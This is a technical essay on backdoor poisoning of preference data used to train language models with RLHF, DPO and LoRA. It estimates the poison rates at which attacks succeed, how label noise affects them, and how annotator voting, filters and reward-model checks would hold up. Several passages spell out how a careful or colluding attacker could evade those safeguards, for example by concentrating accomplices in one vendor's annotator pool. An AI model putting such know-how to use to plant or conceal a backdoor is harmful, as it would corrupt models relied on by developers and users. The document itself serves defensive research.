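Flipping 1% of the labels at random would have a negligible effect, lowering the observed preference in the example above from 0.70 to 0.696. A backdoor attacker concentrates the same number of flips on prompts that contain the trigger, so nearly every label on those prompts is flipped. The next table compares the reward gap that a model would learn from the data in each case, with positive numbers favouring the harmless response.

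| Labels | Gap on ordinary prompts | Gap on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% honest noise, no attack | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1% more flips at random | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1% flips, all on triggered prompts | 0.85 | −0.85 |

Random flips mostly cancel out against honest labels, whereas triggered flips all push the model in the same direction. This is why, in the DPO study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, random flips without a trigger had to cover half the dataset to do serious damage. At 50%, honest and flipped labels balance exactly, so no preference remains.

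Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of annotator noise but not necessarily the effect of poisoning. Aouad and colleagues proved that the achievable reward grows with the number of comparisons at essentially the same rate with or without Bradley-Terry label noise, which affects only a constant in the guaranteed gain. Independent mistakes average out in a larger dataset. If the attacker keeps supplying 1% of the data, however, a larger dataset also contains more examples of the trigger, all favoring the same behavior.

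### Why poisoned accuracy stops near 28%

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the accuracy of poisoned reward models on triggered prompts stopped falling at about 28%. This floor may reflect noise in the test labels rather than resistance to the attack. The same models agreed with the labels on only about 74% of prompts without the trigger, so a model that reversed every judgment when the trigger was present would still score about 26%.

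The floor is therefore roughly 100% minus the ceiling, and label noise probably accounts for much of both. The limited capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model must also contribute, since the 13-billion-parameter model reached 75% to 77%. If a reward model's accuracy is $a$ without the trigger and $a'$ with it, the trigger reverses about $(a - a')/(2a - 1)$ of its judgments. Applying this to Rando and Tramèr's results gives the following estimates.

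| Poison rate | Judgments reversed, 7B | Judgments reversed, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 60% |
| 1% | 66% | 66% |
| 3% | 74% | 89% |
| 4% | 91% | 86% |
| 5% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 97% | 93% |

By this estimate, the trigger reverses about two thirds of the reward model's judgments at a 0.5% poison rate, even though the model's accuracy of 42.5% is close to what guessing would give. The formula assumes that the trigger reverses right and wrong judgments equally often. If it reverses confident judgments first, which are more often right, the true share of reversed judgments at low poison rates is somewhat smaller.

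### Does tolerance of noise explain tolerance of poison?

A poison rate of 0.5% was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward models, which counts against their hypothesis. A consistent pattern of false labels does not cancel out as honest errors do.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the policy resisted poisoning after the reward model had not. PPO no longer uses human labels at that stage, so it cannot average over their errors. DPO learns from the same noisy labels without a reward model, and in experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, it was about as easy to poison as PPO when the poisoning was random.

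A weaker claim is more plausible, that HH-RLHF's noise may have raised the poison rate Rando and Tramèr's attack needed. Noise shrinks the reward gap in favour of harmful answers on triggered prompts just as it shrinks the gap in favour of harmless ones elsewhere, so a policy trained with a strong KL penalty moves less in both directions. If the noise had this effect, part of the robustness comes from the dataset rather than from RLHF, and the same attack might work at a lower poison rate with cleaner data. Rando and Tramèr suggest testing higher-quality data in future work.

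### How much of the poison is poisonous?

If a comparison's original label was wrong, planting a label-flip backdoor in it corrects the label, so the comparison teaches the model to prefer the *harmless* response after the trigger. With 25% wrong labels, about 159 of 212 random swaps would help the attack and 53 would work against it, for a net of roughly 106. In general, this rough count reduces the stated poisoning rate to a share $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its value, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels.

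| Wrong labels in the original data | Net poisoned comparisons out of 212 | Net rate at a stated 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 144 | 3.4% |
| 25% | 106 | 2.5% |
| 39% | 47 | 1.1% |

Some swaps also do nothing, because neither response was harmful in the first place.

A real malicious annotator would read both responses and pick the harmful one, so every poisoned comparison would point in the intended direction. In the worked example, these consistent labels would produce a gap of at least 2.2 in favour of the harmful answer, compared with 0.85 for swapped noisy labels. At β = 0.3, a harmful answer that starts at a probability of 0.01% would rise to 13% with a gap of 2.2 and to less than 0.2% with a gap of 0.85. The published poison rates therefore probably overstate how much data a careful attacker would need to poison.

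This may also partly explain why selected poisoning works so well against DPO. Real labelling errors are more likely on some examples than others. Both *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) model them this way, and the former notes that ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. The pairs on which a clean model is most confident are therefore more likely to have correct labels, so swapping them wastes fewer poisons. Rando and Tramèr's similar selection method gives only mixed support, since it corrupted the reward model more than random poisoning did at 3% but less at 0.5%.

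Noise also affects the measurements. The clean reward model that grades finished policies disagreed with human labels on about 27% of test pairs. Its error rate as a grader may be lower, because some of those labels are wrong and because HH-RLHF has many pairs of similar responses, which are harder to rank than a refusal and an answer like "Run them over!" But it was trained on the same dataset as the poisoned reward model, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes, and averaging over 224 prompts does not remove shared errors. If the clean reward model misses some harmful answers, a working backdoor would look weaker, which would raise the apparent threshold.

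### Methods designed for noisy labels

The DPO variant rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate ε. With $z$ for the implicit reward gap in favour of the chosen response and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, it minimises

$$\ell_{rDPO}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For an observed preference $\tilde p$, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = (\tilde p - \varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the running example that gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.9, so rDPO recovers the preference hidden by the noise. On triggered prompts with swapped labels, however, the observed preference for the harmless response is 0.30, and the correction turns it into 0.1, which restores the poison to full strength along with the clean signal. If a careful attacker pushed the observed preference below 0.25, the loss would have no minimum, and the gap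 in favour of the harmful answer would keep widening throughout training.

In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, rDPO was barely harder to poison than DPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested rDPO more directly in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained simple policies on frozen text embeddings of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, flipped 30% of the labels, and gave rDPO the correct flip rate. The three kinds of flip were random flips, flips on the pairs where they would shift training most, and flips chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target. They then measured how far each policy ended up from one that DPO had trained on clean data, so lower numbers are better.

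| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO with a penalty on parameter changes | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO cut the damage from random flips by about three quarters but made both deliberate attacks worse, and targeted flips did almost four times as much damage as under ordinary DPO. This is what one would expect of a method that assumes independent mistakes.

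Yang and colleagues' own defence, trimming, removes the pairs whose two responses differ most in the embedding, because flipping those labels has the largest effect. It does not try to identify false labels. Trimming worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against targeted flips, trimming alone did slightly worse than no defence, and most of the protection came from the penalty on parameter changes.

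Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test. At lower rates, the defences could do more harm than the attack. In a smaller experiment on 6,000 HH-RLHF comparisons with 5% targeted flips, ordinary DPO ended 0.015 from the clean policy, compared with 0.039 for the versions with a penalty. The attacks also have no trigger, so the results apply only indirectly to backdoors. Trimming would remove only some of a randomly placed backdoor's pairs, since most of them would not be among the most different.

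Label smoothing works in the opposite direction from rDPO. It discourages large reward gaps by training the reward model towards a softened label, such as 90% instead of 100%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that it reduced the effects of noisy preferences. Smoothing should also limit the reward gap that a backdoor can create, but it would limit the gaps learned from honest labels by as much and would not change which response the reward model prefers.

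### What cleaner data would change

Careful data collection can remove much of the noise. In quality checks for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, after the researchers replaced overly simple criteria for harm and began rejecting batches with less than 90% agreement.

Collecting several labels per pair also helps, but less than it would if labellers made independent mistakes. If they did, and each matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, a majority of three should match it 81% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority matched it 77% of the time. Labellers tend to struggle with the same pairs, and voting cannot correct mistakes that most of them share.

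Majority voting can also block an attacker. Suppose one dishonest annotator and two honest ones label each triggered pair, and the honest ones are right 75% of the time. The harmful response wins whenever at least one honest annotator picks it by mistake, which happens on 44% of pairs. The reward model would still learn a slight preference for the harmless response, with a reward gap of 0.25, whereas it would learn to prefer the harmful one if the dishonest annotator labeled the pairs alone. If the honest annotators were right 90% of the time, the attacker would win only 19% of pairs. Dropping pairs with high disagreement, as Nvidia did, would remove many of the attacker's pairs.

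Poison that gets through would do more damage in a clean dataset, because there would be no label noise to shrink the reward gap it creates. Two colluding annotators out of three would win every vote, and a supplier who sells a finished dataset could invent unanimous votes. Cleaner labels would also teach the reward model to favour refusals more strongly on ordinary harmful requests. Under PPO, a policy that refuses more reliably would try harmful responses less often, which would make the poisoned behaviour harder to learn. DPO would not have this exploration problem.

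## Does training a small adapter instead of the whole model change the results?

Some preference poisoning studies train every weight in the model, while others train only a small LoRA adapter. Training only an adapter might make the model learn less from poisoned data or keep an existing backdoor for longer. Either effect would change the poison rate at which an attack seems to work.

### What LoRA changes

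Full fine-tuning can change every entry in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, where $r$ is the rank. The constant α scales the correction. The correction depends on a layer's input only through the $r$ numbers that $A$ computes from it.

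The first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has a hidden width of $d = 4096$. Full training adjusts all $d^2$, or about 16.8 million, numbers in a $d \times d$ weight matrix. An adapter of rank $r = 8$ for the same matrix has $2dr$, or 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

Researchers use LoRA mainly to save memory. The savings matter most for PPO, which keeps four models in memory together: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model, which predicts rewards to steady training. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used rank-8 adapters to run PPO on LLaMA 7B with two graphics cards instead of eight. A machine with eight cards cost about $200,000 at the time.

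Developers of the leading models seldom publish whether they use adapters for preference training. They can afford full fine-tuning, so it is probably the norm for their main models. Adapters are more attractive for customised versions because one server can keep many of them in memory alongside a single base model. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites Apple's language models as an example of LoRA-tuned models on millions of devices.

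### When LoRA matches full training

The most careful general comparison is *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning if the adapters had enough parameters and covered all the layers. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse, even with the same number of parameters.

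LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. For runs of under roughly 100 steps, the best multiplier seemed to be closer to 15. A study that trains an adapter at the learning rate used for full fine-tuning will therefore undertrain it.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training even a rank-1 adapter worked as well as training the whole model. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the rewards contain. Each sampled answer yields about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters.

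The same reasoning suggests that rank 8 is enough to store a backdoor. A preference label is binary, so it carries at most one bit. The 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF therefore carry at most 42,537 bits, fewer than the number of parameters in a rank-8 adapter for one large matrix. The 212 poisoned labels that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models carry at most 212 bits. The learning rate and the choice of layers therefore seem more likely than rank to limit what an adapter learns from poison. Thinking Machines did not test DPO, reward models or poisoned data, so applying its argument here goes beyond its evidence.

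Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself restrains the policy, much as a KL penalty does, because it leaves most weights unchanged. When they removed the KL penalty from PPO, their model beat an older OpenAI model's answers 48.2% of the time, up from 47.5% with the penalty. If they are right, PPO with both LoRA and a KL penalty would restrain a backdoor in two ways.

They lacked the hardware to check this against full fine-tuning, and their result has other possible explanations. Their β was only 0.02, so the penalty may have had little effect. They trained for 100 steps, equivalent to about 50 in the recipe they adapted, which works best between 20 and 80 steps. The policy may not have trained long enough to need a penalty. They also put adapters only on the attention layers, which would slow learning.

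### Does an adapter resist a new backdoor?

Liang and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on poisoned data. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. If a layer receives the input $u$ from one example and $u'$ from the other, its contribution to the kernel contains $u^\top u'$ under full fine-tuning and $u^\top A^\top A\,u'$ under LoRA. Because $A$ has only $r$ rows, $A^\top A$ drops most directions in which the two inputs could differ.

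A backdoor requires the model to treat a prompt with the trigger differently from the same prompt without it. Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA offers fewer ways to separate the two, which makes a backdoor harder to learn. But they expect LoRA to be more vulnerable to random label flips, because there the attacker wants the poisoned examples to interfere with the clean ones, and a simpler model is less able to keep them apart. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training, whereas real training changes LoRA's $A$ matrix.

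Their main experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, with rank-8 adapters on six two-label tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For the backdoor, they added a fixed string to some training examples and gave all of those examples the same label. LoRA resisted this better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%, but did about the same on a grammar task. When they flipped labels at random, without a trigger, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share of flipped labels. Higher ranks made the adapters more vulnerable to backdoors and less vulnerable to random flips.

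However, the low-rank adapters also had a learning rate ten times that of the high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. By Thinking Machines' rule, the high-rank adapters were undertrained, yet they still learned backdoors more readily than the low-rank ones, so the effect of rank on backdoors looks real. The result for random flips is less certain, because a higher learning rate could also make a low-rank adapter fit wrong labels faster.

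The most relevant test is a smaller one on Llama 3.2 3B, because preference training also produces a model that writes text. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on instruction data that was 2% poisoned, using three backdoors meant to make it answer harmful requests.

| Backdoor | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
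| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

Each backdoor succeeded less often with LoRA, but the percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, which would make the gaps only six, four and two prompts. All three backdoors worked well under both methods. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor an adapter. LoRA may hinder a backdoor somewhat, but it does not prevent one.

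None of these tests involved preference data. The classification results probably apply best to reward models, which also learn from binary labels. They are less informative about PPO, where the policy has to write a harmful answer before training can reinforce it. That barrier should be about the same whether training updates an adapter or the whole model.

### Removing a backdoor is a different problem

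When poisoned data plants a backdoor, every triggered example pushes the model in the same direction. Clean fine-tuning data contains no triggered prompts, so it doesn't directly correct the model's response to them. The backdoor disappears only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, and full fine-tuning usually causes more side effects than training an adapter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, without poisoning, and found that LoRA adapters generally learned less of the new task and forgot less of what the model could already do.

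*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) examines the consequences for backdoors. It considers models that already have a working backdoor, with attack success above 95%, and are then fine-tuned on clean data for a related classification task. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning for a rare-word trigger, using figures the paper takes from an earlier study.

| Model | Film reviews, full / LoRA | Product reviews, full / LoRA | Grammar, full / LoRA |
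|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 78% / 99.7% | 43% / 93% | 99.6% / 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 14% / 99.7% | 46% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 100% |
| LLaMA | 34% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Full fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor, though it failed on the grammar task and on LLaMA's product reviews. LoRA almost never weakened it.

Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main cause. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that an adapter overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor $s = \alpha/r$ satisfies

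$$s > \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ is the most that the original weights can stretch an input, $\sigma_\Delta$ is the most that the adapter's correction can stretch it, $\rho_{bd}$ is the strength of the backdoor, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is how much more the correction supports the clean task than the trigger. In practice $\sigma_\Delta$ is far smaller than $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$. The poisoned models were also fairly accurate on the new tasks before fine-tuning (86% for BERT on product reviews), so the adapter had little to learn.

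When Luong and Chen scaled up the adapter's trained correction to LLaMA's weights, attack success eventually fell sharply, but very large scaling factors also reduced accuracy on clean text. They then changed the training to make the adapter learn more of the clean task and avoid the main directions of the original weights. On film reviews, this reduced attack success against BERT from 99.7% to 7.5%.

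Preference training gave a different result. Sanderson and colleagues suppressed an SFT backdoor with clean PPO, using rank-128 adapters. Their rank was higher, they had raised the learning rate to suit LoRA, and their clean reward model favoured refusals, which directly oppose harmful compliance. It is unclear which of these mattered most. Adapters can evidently suppress a backdoor in some conditions, but a customer who adapts a poisoned base model with LoRA should not rely on this.

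### Which way could this bias the thresholds?

The table shows which weights were trained in four of the studies used to compare PPO and DPO.

| Study | Stage | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | SFT, reward model, PPO | Probably all, since they describe no adapters |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | SFT, DPO | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT, DPO | All |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | LoRA, rank 128 |
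| Wu and colleagues | DPO | LoRA |

If adapters learn backdoors less readily, the two best-known comparisons of PPO and DPO are biased in opposite directions. Comparing Rando and Tramèr's 5% for PPO with Pathmanathan and colleagues' 4% to 5% for DPO, both with random poisoning, would make DPO look more robust than it is, while Sanderson and colleagues' comparison would overstate PPO's robustness.

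The first bias could be large, because Pathmanathan and colleagues may have undertrained their adapters. Thinking Machines' rule suggests a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. Their DPO learning rate was $1.41\times10^{-5}$, only about three times the $5\times10^{-6}$ that Sanderson and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. They also set α to 16, half of Thinking Machines' value, which halves the size of the first updates. Together these choices make early training about seven times slower than the rule recommends, although the two studies used different models and optimisers.

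Their results look like slow learning. On Llama 2 7B, the backdoor from 4% random poison took several epochs to become strong, whereas Sanderson and colleagues' DPO runs with full fine-tuning needed only one. The two sets of experiments also differed in model, trigger and measurement, so the learning rate is only one possible explanation. With full fine-tuning, less than 4% poison could still be enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO, even if the poison is chosen at random.

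The second bias is probably smaller. Sanderson and colleagues adjusted their PPO learning rate to compensate for LoRA, and in the Llama 3.2 test LoRA reduced attack success by only two to six points, far less than the gap between their DPO and PPO results. The strong KL penalty and the rarity of harmful answers seem to be better explanations for most of that gap.

For plain label flips without a trigger, adapter experiments may instead overstate the risk. If adapters are more sensitive to random flips, as Liang and colleagues found, full fine-tuning might tolerate even larger shares of flipped labels than Pathmanathan and colleagues needed.

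No published study seems to have trained the same model on the same poisoned preference data, once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning. A fair comparison would cover reward models, DPO and PPO separately, and would first tune each method's learning rate on clean data.

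## Which safeguards in production reward modelling do the experiments leave out?

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks for adversarial labels. This fairly described HH-RLHF, in which the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses. Rando and Tramèr note that a second person could do the ranking, but that Bai and colleagues didn't explore this because they got good results with one annotator. Several developers have since published stricter procedures, but none of the poisoning experiments described so far simulated them.

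### What developers have documented

Nvidia has published unusually detailed accounts of its annotation checks. For *HelpSteer2*, several people rated each response, at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of annotators it considered "untrusted". About half of all annotations were excluded from the final dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people judged each comparison, and each had to justify their choice in 10 to 50 words.

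Meta screened its annotators with four tests, according to *Llama 2*. In one, candidates answered 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, had two annotators label each prompt independently and required 90% agreement. Annotators discussed the remaining disagreements and referred those they couldn't settle to the model's developers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface in which annotators score each of two responses for safety, factual grounding and format before comparing them.

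Much less is public about how the developers of the most capable models check their labels. OpenAI's account of its faulty GPT-4o update lists many tests of the finished model but no checks on individual labels or votes. These developers presumably check labels at least as carefully as Nvidia does, but this is unconfirmed. Other developers may still commonly collect only one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per comparison and drew one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

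### What extra labels do to a backdoor

Screening tests measure skill and familiarity with the guidelines, so a malicious annotator could pass them and start flipping labels later. Having several people label each comparison is a much stronger defence.

If an attacker controls 5% of annotators, and three annotators drawn at random label each comparison by majority vote, the attacker controls the majority on $3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3$, or about 0.7%, of comparisons. But a backdoor attacker also writes the prompt and may be one of the three annotators who label it. The attacker then needs to control at least one of the other two, which happens $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, of the time.

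If attackers write 5% of the prompts and determine the label on 10% of those comparisons, about 0.5% of the dataset has a label they chose. Poisoning 0.5% of the data corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models, but those models were never trained on an honest label for a prompt containing the trigger. In this example, about 90% of the comparisons with the trigger keep an honest label, which trains the reward model to ignore the trigger.

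Mistakes by honest annotators weaken this protection. The table assumes that the prompt's author votes, that the other two voters are drawn at random, and that honest annotators make mistakes independently. A positive reward gap means that the harmless response gets the higher reward.

| Honest annotators are right | Attacker wins triggered comparisons | Reward gap on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
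| Always | 10% | 2.2 |
| 90% of the time | 27% | 1.0 |
| 75% of the time | 49% | 0.03 |

Even with HH-RLHF's level of noise, the reward model would not learn to prefer the harmful answer. A reward gap near zero could still suit an attacker who had also poisoned the SFT data, because the rewards would then not push PPO to remove the behaviour. With five annotators and Nvidia's rule of keeping the three closest ratings, the attacker would need two accomplices among the other four annotators. The attacker would have them on about 1.4% of triggered comparisons if honest annotators agree with each other.

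All of these figures assume that annotators are assigned at random. But a separate vendor, Translated, supplied the annotators for the multilingual fifth of *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If an attacker's people made up 5% of all annotators but all worked on that part, they would be about a quarter of its pool, and the chance that at least one of the other two voters was an accomplice would rise from 10% to 44%.

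Poisoning is also harder when the people who judge the responses don't write the prompts. Nvidia took the prompts for that dataset from public collections of chatbot conversations and used 17 models to write the responses. Its annotators could not add a trigger, and they had almost no harmful answers to prefer because Nvidia had filtered out harmful content. A jailbreak backdoor would have to enter through the safety data instead. The safety data for a later Nvidia model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), was a separate synthetic set.

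Editing and separate safety scores help only if someone honest is involved. Some annotators for Llama 3 edited responses. An honest editor would turn the attacker's harmful answer into a harmless one, giving the reward model a correct comparison on a prompt with the trigger. If annotators also score each response for safety, an attacker must either lie twice or leave a contradiction that software could detect, such as a preferred response with a failing safety score.

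Removing annotators who often disagree with others, as Nvidia's vendor did, would catch someone who flips every label, but an attacker who flips only a few would be hard to tell from a careless annotator. If honest annotators agree with their colleagues 73% of the time, an attacker who flips one label in ten would agree about 68% of the time. Over 200 comparisons, roughly 7% of honest annotators would score that low by chance, or about 70 people in a pool of 1,000.

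### Would tests of the reward model reveal it?

Developers routinely test reward models on comparisons left out of training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia used two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and an internal validation set. Rando and Tramèr's reward model stayed about 74% accurate on ordinary comparisons even at a 10% poison rate, so such tests would miss a label-flip backdoor.

An internal validation set drawn from the same poisoned collection could make things worse, because it would also contain the trigger and the flipped labels. At 5% poison, the backdoored reward model would agree with about 74% of the set's labels, and a clean one with about 71%, because the clean model would disagree with most of the flipped labels. A developer choosing between the two on this score would pick the backdoored one.

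A more useful test would be to find phrases that recur in the training prompts of only a few annotators, add each one to ordinary test prompts, and check whether the reward model's rankings reverse. Even with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger lowered the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward model so much that 100 test comparisons would easily reveal the drop. The test would work less well for natural triggers such as angry language. I am not aware of any developer that has documented a test like this.

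### Can a filter find the poisoned comparisons?

A developer could also search the dataset for suspicious examples before the final training run. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four filters for this, mostly borrowed from image classification, on DPO models trained with 5% poisoned data.

The spectral filter looks for examples whose internal representations line up with the direction in which the dataset varies most. This often separates poisoned examples from clean ones in image classifiers, but it did not for Mistral 7B. Another test grouped examples by their gradients in the last layer of a Llama model. The only clusters made up mostly of poison held one to five examples each, so deleting them would have changed almost nothing.

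Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss also missed most of the poison. This filter relies on false labels conflicting with what the model has learned, but backdoor labels conflict with very little because they all favour the same behaviour on triggered prompts. Once the model has learned the trigger, those examples are no harder to fit than correctly labelled ones.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of the poison the attacker had selected by DPO score, but little of the poison placed randomly or selected by gradient. The pairs selected by DPO score probably have a low loss because their two responses differ so clearly. On a dataset the size of HH-RLHF's harmlessness half, this filter would delete about 1,300 poisoned pairs and 3,000 clean ones. Poison would still make up about 2.2% of the remaining data, and 1% selected poison was enough to give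 Mistral a strong backdoor after five epochs.

A weakness of these filters is that they judge the data with a model that has already learned from the poison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that avoids this by training a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified comparisons. The filter keeps an unverified comparison only if its label agrees with the gold model and with either language model judges or the best current reward model.

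A rough calculation suggests that filtering with the gold model would work well against label flips. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model was about equally accurate with and without the trigger (73.3% and 73.1%), so the trigger has little effect on a clean model's accuracy. If the gold model agrees with 73% of honest labels and 27% of flipped ones, filtering would cut a 5% poison rate to 1.9% and a 0.5% rate to 0.2%. Many of the remaining flips would do little harm, because the original labels on those pairs were probably wrong. Filtering would also discard 27% of the honest labels, but a developer with tens of millions of comparisons would still have enough. The protection disappears if the attacker's comparisons are among the verified ones.

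Filters for known patterns are easier to build, but they can't remove a trigger that nobody has identified. When Nvidia found that some of the models writing its SFT data were producing political or nationalistic language, it removed examples containing phrases such as "our values".

### Inspecting the reward model's features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for a better way to rank comparisons using the reward model's internal activity. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features. Only 64 of its 16,384 features could be active at once.

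To find features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared how strongly each feature activated on chosen and rejected responses, then asked GPT-4o to rate the features with the largest differences. They kept 32, including some that activate on refusals of illegal requests and others that activate on insults or instructions for hacking. A comparison scores high if the chosen response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response does.

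They used this score to attack the data by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, without a trigger, and to clean it by removing the lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models. The second method picks comparisons by the gap between the reward model's scores, much like the DPO score.

| How comparisons were picked | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped | Safety, 4% removed |
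|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 92.3 / 94.9 | 89.4 / 89.1 | 92.3 / 94.9 |
| At random | 92.8 / 93.9 | 84.1 / 84.6 | 93.0 / 94.3 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 / 81.1 | 57.5 / 54.5 | 92.8 / 94.5 |
| By SAFER's features | 71.8 / 75.1 | 91.3 / 90.5 | 94.2 / 96.5 |

Flipping by features did the most damage to safety but left chat accuracy intact, so a general benchmark would not reveal the damage. Cleaning had a much smaller effect, a gain of under two points. Random changes to the data moved the safety score by up to about a point, so part of this gain could be noise.

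Shi and colleagues cleaned ordinary data and did not plant triggers, so it is unclear whether the method would catch a backdoor. It might, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so a flipped comparison between a clear refusal and a harmful answer should rank near the bottom, where the cleaning removes it. But ordinary data contains similar comparisons. In one example, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the *chosen* response explains how to cover one's tracks. The cleaning removes 4% of the data, so it could miss the poisoned comparisons if enough of these errors rank below them.

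The search for safety features would probably overlook the trigger. Both responses share the prompt that contains the trigger, so a feature that detects it would activate about equally on both and get a contrast score near zero. A reward model that had learned the backdoor might also represent harmful answers differently when the trigger is present, which would distort the scores. Cleaning can also remove useful comparisons. When a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", the helpful answer was rightly chosen over a refusal, but the comparison got a negative score.

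### Do combined rewards help?

Production training often combines several rewards, and in principle a clean reward can cancel a poisoned one. Suppose the poisoned reward model scores a harmful answer 2 points above the refusal on a triggered prompt, and a clean safety reward scores it 2 points below. With equal weights, the gap is zero. With 70% of the weight on the poisoned reward and 30% on the clean one, a gap of 0.8 remains in the attacker's favour. At β = 0.3, a harmful answer that starts at a probability of 0.01% would reach only about 0.1%, compared with 7% under the poisoned reward model alone, but at β = 0.1 it would reach 23%.

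A separate safety reward is also the obvious target for a jailbreak attack, because its training data contains the harmful answers. It helps only if its comparisons come from different people than those for the other rewards. The weight given to each reward matters too, because adding new signals can weaken the effect of a reward that was limiting bad behaviour, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

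*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training that combines a human preference reward with separate rewards for following the prompt and penalties for unwanted content and known reward hacks. The added rewards and penalties would limit an attack on the preference reward only if pursuing the attacker's goal lowered one of those rewards or triggered a penalty.

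Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. This cancels mistakes that differ from one model to the next, but models trained on the same poisoned comparisons would all learn the same trigger. Splitting the data by annotator would help more. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on five groups of annotators, and the attacker's labels all fall in one group. On triggered prompts, the four clean models might score the refusal 0.85 higher than the harmful answer, while the poisoned model scores it 2.2 lower. The refusal would still come out ahead, by 0.24 using the average gap or 0.85 using the median.

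Weight averaging merges several reward models by averaging their parameters. Google DeepMind researchers tested the best-known version, WARM, on summarising text, so their results do not show whether it would remove a planted trigger. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that ensembles and weight averaging make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

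### Testing the model before release

OpenAI tests each candidate model on standard datasets, has staff experts talk to it, runs safety evaluations and gives it to a small share of users. If a model might be at the frontier, people inside and outside the company also red-team it by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

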